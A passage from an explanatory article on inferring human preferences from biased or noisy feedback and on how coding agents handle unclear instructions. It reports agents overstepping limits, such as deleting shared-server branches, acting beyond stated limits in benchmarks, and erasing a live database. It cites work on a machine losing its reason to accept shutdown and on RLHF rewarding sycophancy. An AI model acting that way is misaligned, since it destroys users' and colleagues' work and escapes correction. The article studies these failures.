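| 5 | A | 93% |
| 6 | B | 84% |
| 7 | A | 93% |
| 8 | A | 97% |
| 9 | B | 93% |
| 10 | A | 97% |

After a hundred choices in the same proportion, the odds in favour of A are about 500 trillion to one. It would take forty choices of B in a row to bring them back to even.

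The same thing happens if the assistant estimates the size of the preference. If the true reward gap between A and B is −0.7, and the assistant starts with the normal prior used earlier for two flights, which has a standard deviation of 1.4, then after ten choices its most probable gap is +0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.6. After a hundred choices, the assistant is more certain but no more correct, because its most probable gap is +0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.2, about seven standard deviations from the true gap.

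Inference therefore leads to always booking the option that most of the answers favour. That made every booking right when 70% of the orders were correct, but this traveller chooses wrongly 70% of the time, so every booking is wrong. Obeying them would get them the direct flight 30% of the time.

Language models can learn a similar error from people who reward agreement. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses raters who tend to prefer answers that endorse the view in the prompt. A reward model trained on their choices can learn that agreement is good in itself, even if the prompts cover both sides of an issue, because the raters favour whichever side the user took.

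### Preferences and irrationality look alike

It might seem that an assistant could learn the traveller's habits along with their preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can't separate the two. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns a reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. An observer who knows the person's complete behaviour $\pi$ learns only that

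$$p(R) = \pi.$$

For any reward function, some planner satisfies this equation. Three extreme explanations fit everything a person could ever do:

| Explanation | What the person wants | How the person chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | To do exactly what they do | Always takes the best action |
| Perfectly irrational | To do anything else | Always takes the worst action |
| Indifferent | Nothing | Follows a fixed pattern regardless of reward |

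In the earlier flight lists, the cheapest flight always left first, so the assistant couldn't tell whether the person wanted a low price or an early departure. Seeing other lists resolves that ambiguity. But when a person makes systematic mistakes, even an observer who knows what they would do in every situation can't tell which choices reflect their preferences and which reflect their mistakes.

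When explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. The three extreme explanations need little more than a program for the behaviour itself. A sensible explanation also has to specify the person's biases, including why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They argue, but don't prove, that a sensible explanation is therefore probably longer. They do prove that reversing the signs of both the reward and the planner gives an explanation of almost the same length, so simplicity can't be used to distinguish a person's reward function from its opposite.

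In their example, Alice has a strong poker hand and decides to call Bob's bet. If she wants money, she has judged from the cards that she will probably win. If she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win, she has judged from his confidence that she will probably lose. These opposite goals lead to the same action. An observer could tell them apart by how her brain reached the decision, but only if the observer knew which parts of her brain represented the cards and which represented Bob's behaviour.

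People judge each other's goals and mistakes, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that they must share "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. A machine needs such assumptions too, and it can't get them from observation alone.

The usual assumption is that people choose better options more often. Another assumption is that the learner knows what kind of bias the person has. *Human irrationality* (2021) found that some biases help a learner that knows about them, because behaviour then reveals more about the person's preferences. Wrongly assuming that a biased person's errors were random did far more harm than the biases themselves. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a poor reward nearby because they can't see a much better one further off, and a learner that assumes random errors concludes that the two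 rewards are worth about the same.

Experiments can help if the learner makes some assumption about how the bias works. Suppose the site reverses the list and the traveller now chooses A only 10% of the time, down from 70%. If being listed first adds a fixed bonus $b$ to a flight's apparent reward, and $d$ is the true gap between A and B, then

$$d + b = \log\frac{0.7}{0.3} \approx 0.85, \qquad d - b = \log\frac{0.1}{0.9} \approx -2.20.$$

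This gives $d \approx -0.7$ and $b \approx 1.5$, so the traveller prefers B and the habit is about twice as strong as the preference. The calculation assumes that the traveller doesn't value a flight for being listed first. That is a reasonable assumption for flights, but a similar one is harder to justify for a rater who prefers polite answers, since politeness may be part of what they want.

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) tried to use a neural network to learn from data how people plan. This sometimes worked better than assuming the wrong biases. But the network only approximated planning, which reduced accuracy much more than learning the biases improved it.

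### How much accuracy the human model needs

No model of a person will be perfect, and *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) finds that a small error in the model can cause a very large error in the inferred reward. The paper considers demonstrations with continuous actions, such as how far to turn a steering wheel. For any model and any set of these demonstrations, there is a possible person whose behaviour is as close to the model as desired in every situation, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward weights is more than half the largest possible.

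The proof changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions in the data. A tall, extremely thin spike in the probability of turning the wheel by 12.31 degrees hardly affects overall behaviour. But if 12.31 is the recorded action, the spike can completely change which reward function best explains the data. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely, since real people who often turn the wheel by 12.31 degrees also turn it by 12.3.

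They prove a bound that rules such cases out. It requires the log-probability of each action to be strongly concave in the reward weights, both for the real person and for the model. Roughly, once raising a weight has started to make an action less likely, raising it further can't make the action more likely again. If $\theta^*$ is the estimate from a correct model and $\tilde\theta$ the estimate from the assumed one, then

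$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_s\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{person}\,\|\,\text{model})\big],$$

where $c$ measures how strong the concavity is and the average on the right is over the situations $s$ that the person meets. With $c = 1$ and a divergence of 0.02 nats, the typical error in the weights is at most 0.2. Halving the divergence halves the bound on the squared error.

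Large errors can still do harm despite the bound. Because of the traveller's clicking habit, their choices diverge by about 0.27 nats from what the assistant's model predicts for the true reward, and the squared error in the estimated gap is about 2.3. The guarantees can also be too loose to use for particular biases. If a person discounts future rewards by 20% per step and the model assumes 10%, then with five actions and rewards of up to 1, the formula of Hong and colleagues allows a divergence of up to 50 nats.

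Their experiments were more encouraging. In small grid worlds, they simulated people who overestimated their control over where they moved or focused too much on the near future. They also recorded ten people landing a simulated spacecraft, who tended to underestimate gravity and crash before reaching the pad. As the researchers moved the learner's model of the players from near-perfect play towards their real behaviour, the error in the inferred reward fell steadily. But the learner had to infer only one number in each task, such as the position of the landing pad. The improved models were also mixtures that included the players' real behaviour, so a designer who doesn't know a person's bias can't improve the model this way.

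*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) concludes, more pessimistically, that many plausible errors in the human model can badly distort the inferred reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that none of the three standard models of behaviour is robust to arbitrary small changes. These results concern guarantees against every small error, while the bound of Hong and colleagues assumes that the worst ones don't occur. Better human models should therefore help in ordinary cases, but a designer can't be sure that a nearly correct model is good enough.

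A person who is still learning is harder to model. According to *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), an observer who knows only that the person's average loss shrinks over time can learn which action the person prefers in each situation, but nothing about how the other actions compare. To rank the other actions, the observer needs the person to choose them sometimes, and to choose the better ones more often.

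### Wrong labels in practice

Robotics researchers usually test robustness by reversing some of a simulated teacher's labels. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark with several kinds of imperfect teacher, including one that gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. The paper tested several methods, including PEBBLE, which lets a simulated robot explore before it collects any comparisons and rescores all its past experience whenever its reward model changes. PEBBLE did well with correct labels and often poorly with wrong ones. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a 20% loss in performance at a 10% error rate. Softened labels helped when there were few labels and no errors, but made little difference when some labels were wrong.

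Xie and colleagues' method discards reward functions in batches. Unlike the exact flight calculator, their learner doesn't reject a reward function over a single conflicting label. It collects $N$ comparisons and counts each as a vote for the reward functions that agree with it. It keeps a reward function $\theta$ if

$$V(\theta) \ge \lfloor(1-\gamma)N\rfloor,$$

where $V(\theta)$ is the number of votes and $\gamma$ is the largest share of wrong labels the designer expects in any batch. With ten comparisons and $\gamma = 0.2$, a reward function needs eight votes. The true one always survives if no batch contains more than two wrong labels, and the learner doesn't need to know which labels are wrong.

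Nobody can list every possible neural network, so the learner keeps 16 that have passed every vote so far. It asks only about pairs on which at least five of them disagree with the rest, and the robot plans with their average reward. The baseline in the following results used PEBBLE's way of learning rewards. Scores are averages over five runs, and higher is better:

| Task | Method | No wrong labels | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | 30% wrong |
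|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swing up a pole | Baseline | 143 | 101 | 52 | 43 |
| Swing up a pole | Batch voting | 138 | 137 | 131 | 111 |
| Walk | Baseline | 444 | 421 | 402 | 277 |
| Walk | Batch voting | 459 | 441 | 447 | 417 |
| Stand up | Baseline | 107 | 86 | 84 | 69 |
| Stand up | Batch voting | 135 | 148 | 118 | 107 |

When 10% of the labels were wrong, the baseline lost 29%, 5% and 20% of its score on the three tasks. Batch voting kept 79% to 91% of its score even when 30% of the labels were wrong.

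The researchers set $\gamma$ to the true error rate, which a designer wouldn't know. In a separate test on the walking task with 20% wrong labels, setting it to 30% did little harm, but setting it to zero hurt performance badly. Even when $\gamma$ matches the true error rate, a batch can contain more errors than the method allows. If each label independently has a 20% chance of being wrong, a batch of ten contains more than two errors about 32% of the time, so at $\gamma = 0.2$ the true reward function has only a 2% chance of remaining a candidate after ten batches. The method may still work if a nearly correct reward function remains, but the guarantee no longer applies.

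Voting can't correct a majority that is wrong. In the traveller's ten choices, the true preference gets three votes and the false one gets seven. Only a threshold of three votes or lower keeps the true preference, and it keeps the false one too.

Errors that follow a pattern can also defeat methods that filter out suspicious labels. *RIME* (2024) treats labels as suspect when they conflict strongly with its current reward model, and it beat PEBBLE with real non-expert teachers. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) tested RIME on errors that depend on what the teacher sees. On a running task with 40% wrong labels, RIME scored 309 when the errors were random, but almost zero when they fell on pairs that looked alike and that the reward model was uncertain about. Such errors don't conflict strongly with the model's predictions,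 so the filter has trouble detecting them.

Some patterns of error did less harm than random errors. When a small vision-language model judged images of a balancing pole, 46% of its labels were wrong, but the robot learned far better than it did with random errors at the same rate. Most of the mistakes involved nearly identical images, where choosing the wrong one mattered little, so an error rate alone is a poor guide to how much damage the errors will do.

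### Doubting the person's answers

A learner can include the person's possible biases in its posterior. Suppose the assistant starts with a 20% probability that the traveller has a clicking habit of the strength estimated above. After the ten choices, it assigns a 79% probability to the traveller preferring A, compared with 97% if it ignores the possible habit. More choices from the same list move this figure towards 80% but never beyond. A traveller who likes A and sometimes chooses wrongly would make the same choices as one who likes B and clicks on whatever comes first, so the assistant's prior determines how it divides its belief between these two explanations.

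The assistant still books A, which remains the better choice, but this doubt gives it a reason to reverse the list. Two choices of B from reversed lists would lower its confidence in A from 80% to 31%. An assistant that had never considered the habit would treat those choices as two more slips. Including the bias therefore helps mainly when the learner can test which explanation is right.

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, apply a similar idea to language models. A second language model estimates the probability $D$ that a rater's choice reflects a known bias, such as ignoring how rare something is. The reward model then assumes that the rater chose A over B with probability

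$$\sigma\big(w\,(r(A)-r(B))\big), \qquad w = \sigma\big(k(t-D)\big),$$

where $k$ and $t$ are settings. With $k = 10$ and $t = 0.5$, $w$ is 0.98 for a choice with $D = 0.1$ and 0.02 for one with $D = 0.9$, so the second hardly affects the reward model. In their main tests, three quarters of the labels favoured the biased answer. The trained models chose the unbiased answer more often than models trained in the usual way, with no loss on unrelated tasks.

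The extra information came from outside the ratings. The judge could already partly recognize biased reasoning, and the researchers used 20 checked examples of each bias to correct it where it had the direction of the bias backwards. These are normative assumptions in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. They are fairly safe for errors in probability, where there is a right answer, but a judge that treated unusual tastes as biases would replace the rater's preferences with its own.

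### Noticing that nothing fits

A learner can also check whether any of its candidate reward functions explains the person's behaviour. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) points out that a posterior only compares the candidates with each other, so one can get a high probability even if they all fit badly. The paper's robot arm estimates how well its best candidate explains a person's push or demonstration, and adjusts how much it learns from that input accordingly.

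Milli and colleagues' robot defers to human orders when its model of the person's preferences appears to lack a feature. Suppose an assistant's model includes only price, and the traveller orders the middle-priced of three flights. No weight on price makes that flight the best, so either the traveller made a mistake or the model lacks a feature. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks, for each one separately, whether the reward function that best explains the order would recommend the same action. If the check fails too often, the robot keeps obeying from then on. In simulation, this improved results when features were missing and made no lasting difference when none were.

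The test relies on the robot using the maximum-likelihood estimate, because such a robot follows a single order whenever some allowed reward function makes that order the best choice. A robot that uses the posterior mean may disobey such an order because of its prior, so its disobedience wouldn't clearly indicate a missing feature.

Neither check would catch the traveller's clicking habit, because a preference for A with random slips explains the choices perfectly. A cautious designer would both check for a bad fit, which detects behaviour the model can't explain, and include possible biases in the model, which helps with behaviour it explains wrongly. Even together, these methods give no protection against a bias that nobody has thought of and that looks like an ordinary preference.

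A designer may not want obedience to the most important orders to depend on either method. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that a programmer's error in the set of possible reward functions can remove a machine's reason to follow a shutdown command. He argues for designs that would still shut down if most of the machine's model were wrong, as long as one small, verified part worked correctly.

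## Software agents given unclear instructions

The learners in the last section saw many choices or demonstrations. An agent built on a language model often gets one short instruction, and may then edit files, run commands or change live systems.

### A request to clean up old branches

Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, keeps an internal log of cases where an agent did more than the user intended. Its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes several examples adapted from this log. In one, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a piece of software, and programmers keep branches on their own computers and on a shared server, where colleagues may be using them. The agent listed the branches on the server, selected those whose names matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them.

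The user may have meant only the branches on their own computer. They hadn't told the agent to leave the server alone, so the agent didn't disobey an order. The request fitted at least two goals, and the agent treated one of them as certain. In a similar case, a user said "cancel my job" and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else.

### Removing details from a task

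*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents notice missing information and ask for it. It used 500 real bug reports and change requests from Python projects. The language model GPT-4o rewrote each one as a short summary, leaving out details such as code and error messages. GPT-4o also played the user, with access to the full report or request and the locations of the relevant files. If an agent asked for anything else, GPT-4o replied that it didn't have the information.

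In the first experiment, the researchers required the agents to ask questions. All six models solved significantly more of the shortened tasks than they did without asking, with relative improvements of up to 74%. Asking didn't fully make up for the missing details. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate on the full reports, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 up to 80%, DeepSeek-v2 59% and Llama 3.1 54%.

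In the second experiment, the agents could choose whether to ask. Each received either the full report or the summary, with instructions that encouraged questions to varying degrees. A question about a full report counted as needless, and a summary that prompted no question counted as a miss:

| Model | Needless, mild encouragement | Missed, mild encouragement | Needless, strong encouragement | Missed, strong encouragement |
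|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8% | 44% | 3% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0% | 81% | 36% | 10% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0% | 97% | 6% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 30% | 31% | 4% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46% | 57% | 93% | 6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Strong encouragement made Llama ask questions about 94% of the summaries and 93% of the full reports, so whether it asked hardly depended on whether information was missing. Claude Sonnet 4 was much better at distinguishing summaries from full reports. Qwen never asked in this experiment, although it solved more tasks when the researchers forced it to ask.

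The models also differed in what they asked. Claude Sonnet 4 got about as much information from four questions per task as Qwen did from six, because it looked through the code first and asked only about what it couldn't find there. DeepSeek often asked about technical details that a user wouldn't know. The simulated user answered promptly and patiently, so real users might get less benefit from the same questions. The summaries also left out more than people's vague reports usually do, which should have made the gaps easier to notice.

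### Limits that nobody stated

Agents usually fail to finish a task when the instructions leave out the goal, but they may still finish when the instructions leave out a limit. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of omission with newer models, including GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4. It used versions of 48 tasks that left out the goal, the context (such as which data source to use) or the limits on what the agent was allowed to do. Each of five models was tested with each of four harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work. The full experiment, which also included ambiguous versions of the tasks, took 20,160 runs.

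| Information given to the agent | Finished the task | Stayed within the limits | Did both | Did both, if its questions had been answered (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| No goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| No context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| No limits | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

When the instructions didn't state the user's limits, agents finished as many tasks as before, but never within those limits. A user who checked only whether the work was done would miss the violations. The score of zero is harsh, since the researchers judged agents by rules the agents had not seen and gave them tools that could break those rules. Still, it shows that an agent's success at a task is poor evidence that the user would approve of its methods.

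Nobody answered the agents' questions in these runs, so an agent that sensibly stopped to ask counted as not finishing. To estimate what answers would have achieved, Huang and colleagues took each run in which an agent asked a question and substituted that agent's average result on the complete version of the task. The estimated success rate rose by 24 percentage points when the goal was missing, but by only 3 when the limits were missing, because the agents seldom asked about limits. Agents asked questions in only 8.5% to 10.7% of the runs with missing or ambiguous information under three of the four harnesses, and in 26.6% under the fourth, NullClaw.

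An agent that weighed the possible damage would ask for clarification more often when a mistake could do more harm. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, found almost no sign of this. They gave agents 69 kinds of maintenance task, such as deleting old files or restarting a service, and switched off the usual requests for permission. They varied how clearly the instruction stated the action, how clearly it identified the target, and whether a mistake would be contained or affect a shared system. Agents acted in 65.5% of the runs where a mistake would be contained and 64.0% of those where it would affect a shared system.

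When agents acted, they changed the wrong thing or did more than necessary in 56% to 68% of cases, depending on the model and harness. Unclear targets worsened results the most. When the target was fully named, 68% of actions were correct and no broader than necessary, but this fell to 9% when the target was described by a phrase that fitted several objects, such as "the old one".

Agents asked more often when the target was unclear. Ji and colleagues suggest this is because a missing target gives the agent a specific question to ask, such as which of three folders the user means, whereas a warning that the system is shared doesn't identify any missing information. The harness also mattered. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs with OpenAI's harness and 10.5% with another, possibly because OpenAI's includes a tool for asking the user.

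### How ratings can discourage questions

How developers train language models may explain some of this reluctance. Suppose that 60% of the people who send a certain request want version A and 40% want version B. Raters score a single reply, giving 1 to the version they wanted, 0 to the other, and 0.5 to a clarifying question, because it leaves the work undone. A model that always produces A scores 0.6 on average, so training favours guessing over asking. If raters instead scored the conversation after one more turn, a model that asked would have produced the right version for everyone, and would score 0.9 even after losing 0.1 for the delay.

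Comparisons can favour guessing even when raters see the later turns. The 60% of people who wanted A would still prefer the immediate guess because it saved them a step, so the guess would win 60% of the comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that is a reward gap of $\log(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$. If the guess and the question started out equally likely, the optimal policy under a KL penalty of strength 0.1 would make the guess about 58 times as likely as the question. The comparisons don't show that a wrong guess sets the other 40% back far more than a question delays the majority.

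Ji and colleagues argue that rewarding agents for completing tasks selects for a bias towards action. They propose training that rewards agents for asking a question when the target or scope is unclear and for acting when the instruction is complete, with a higher bar for irreversible or wide-ranging actions.

One way to reward questions is by how much they reduce uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) argues that without a signal of this kind, models tend to ask safe, generic questions that reveal little. If $\theta$ is what the user wants and $y$ is the answer, the information gain of a question is

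$$H(\theta) - \mathbb{E}_y\big[H(\theta \mid y)\big], \qquad H(\theta) = -\sum_\theta p(\theta)\log_2 p(\theta).$$

If the user could mean any of four folders with equal probability, asking which one gains 2 bits of information. Asking for "more details" gains nothing if the user replies "the old folder" and all four are old. But information gain doesn't account for how much harm a wrong choice would do. Settling which of two equally likely file names to use gains 1 bit, and so does settling which of two equally likely folders to delete. A reward based on the value of information would usually be higher for the question about deletion.

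*Asking What Matters* (2026) instead measures how much each kind of detail helps an agent succeed. It uses 700 software tasks with missing information and calculates each detail's Shapley value, which is its average contribution over every order in which the details could arrive. Suppose an agent solves 20% of tasks with neither the error message nor a description of the correct behaviour, 40% with the message alone, 30% with the description alone and 70% with both. The message adds 20 points if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 30. The description's Shapley value is 20. A reward based on these values would favour asking for the message first. According to the paper, more questions don't necessarily improve results, because irrelevant or unusable answers can offset what the agent learns.

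### How often agents ask in real use

Anthropic has studied how people work with Claude Code. On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it, according to a summary from CFA UK, an association of investment professionals. The comparison covers 500,000 interactive sessions, according to figure captions reproduced by MarketNews. Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents?* reports that 35% of the agent's stops were to offer a choice between approaches, 21% to gather diagnostic information, and 13% to clarify a vague request.

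People interrupted the agent most often to supply missing technical context (32% of interruptions). Perhaps the agent should have asked for it in some of these cases. The field data can't show how many questions the agent should have asked but didn't, because nobody knows what each user wanted. In Ambig-SWE, the researchers knew which details were missing because they had removed them.

An agent's questions matter more when people stop checking each step. New users let Claude Code run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%, although experienced users also interrupted more often. Agents can work more independently without producing worse results. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026, copy in the Greek Courier) reports that between August and December, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic employees' hardest tasks doubled,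 while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

### Published rules

OpenAI's *Model Spec* is a public document that describes how the company's models should behave. An earlier version (2025) gives the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". To prevent this, OpenAI wanted the assistant to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask the user where appropriate.

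OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. It explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it wants models to use good judgement where their instructions don't cover a situation. Mowshowitz (2026) describes the changes in more detail in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. When a request is ambiguous, the model should cover all the likely meanings if it can. It should seek clarification as needed or offer a safer alternative, and check with users who might not endorse their request on reflection. The model can predict what a user would choose, but it shouldn't treat the prediction "as a decision the user has already made".

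A written answer can easily cover every meaning by including both a short version and a long one. This doesn't work for the request about old branches, because covering both meanings would delete the most branches. Agents therefore have to rely on the guidance to clarify "as needed", which sets no threshold. Mowshowitz criticises many of the new examples for having obvious answers, which makes them little help in hard cases. OpenAI also acknowledges that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", a line quoted in KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026).

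Anthropic uses a stricter rule in Claude Code's auto mode, where a second model reviews risky actions before they run. The reviewing model treats anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so "clean up my branches" doesn't permit deleting a batch of them. In a test on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, the reviewing model let 17% through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it recognised the danger but wrongly decided that the user had consented. A user who said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) had not clearly agreed to overwrite the project's history. The reviewing model therefore has to interpret the same unclear instruction as the agent.

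### When a question is worth asking

*LHAW* (2026), a study of long tasks with missing information, concludes that current agents lack a reliable way to ask only when the information is worth the interruption. A simple rule shows what such a decision involves. Let $p$ be the chance that the agent's guess is wrong, $R$ the cost of repairing a wrong guess, and $c$ the cost of interrupting the user. If an answer would settle the matter, the agent should ask when

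$$pR > c, \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad p > \frac{c}{R}.$$

Suppose an interruption costs the user two minutes, and measure repairs in minutes too:

| Action | Chance of a wrong guess | Cost of repair | Average cost of guessing | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rename a file | 30% | 1 | 0.3 | Act |
| Rename a file that other programs open by name | 30% | 60 | 18 | Ask |
| Delete a folder that has a backup | 5% | 10 | 0.5 | Act |
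| Delete a folder that has no backup | 5% | 480 | 24 | Ask |

The agent should rename the ordinary file even if it is very unsure of the name, because a wrong name is less trouble than a question. It should ask before deleting the folder that has no backup unless it is more than 99.6% sure. How hard an action is to undo matters more than what kind of action it is, so the agent may need to ask before renaming a file if that is hard to reverse, but not before deleting a folder that is easy to restore.

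The rule leaves out safer ways to act. If the agent moves the folder to a trash directory instead of deleting it, a wrong guess might waste five minutes instead of 480. If the move takes 0.1 minutes, the average time lost is 0.1 + 0.05 × 5 = 0.35 minutes, which is less than for either asking or deleting. The agent can also look for more evidence before it asks, as Claude Sonnet 4 did. If the task is to write a report, the agent can state its assumption and continue, and the user can correct the assumption before relying on the report. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) distinguishes three responses to vague requests: stating an assumption and continuing, asking, and not noticing the problem.

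The time lost by asking, $c$, also changes. If the user is away overnight and the agent would sit idle for eight hours, $c$ rises to 480 minutes, and an agent following the rule would delete the folder without asking. A sensible agent would leave the folder alone and do other work until the user returned. Frequent questions also make the answers less useful. Anthropic reports that users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission requests and stop paying close attention after a while. A needless question about a file name can therefore make the user less likely to answer a later question about a folder carefully.

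A mistake may harm people other than those the agent interrupts. For the branches on the shared server, $R$ should include the colleagues' lost work, which the user may not have the authority to risk. Some losses can't be undone, so no estimate of repair effort applies to them.

Most importantly, the agent has to estimate $p$ itself. In Ji and colleagues' experiment, agents given the least clear targets still acted in 36% to 81% of runs, depending on the model and harness. When they acted, they changed a wrong object 75% of the time. At that error rate, if asking interrupts the user for two minutes, guessing makes sense only when a repair takes less than 2.7 minutes. An agent can also be wrong about the facts when the request is clear. *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a setup mistake on the engineer Alexey Grigorev's new laptop led Claude Code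 to erase his live website and its database when it should have removed only duplicates. He recovered the data with help from Amazon's support staff. An agent that is confident for a bad reason will calculate that it needn't ask, so Ji and colleagues recommend requiring confirmation for irreversible or wide-ranging actions, however sure the agent is.
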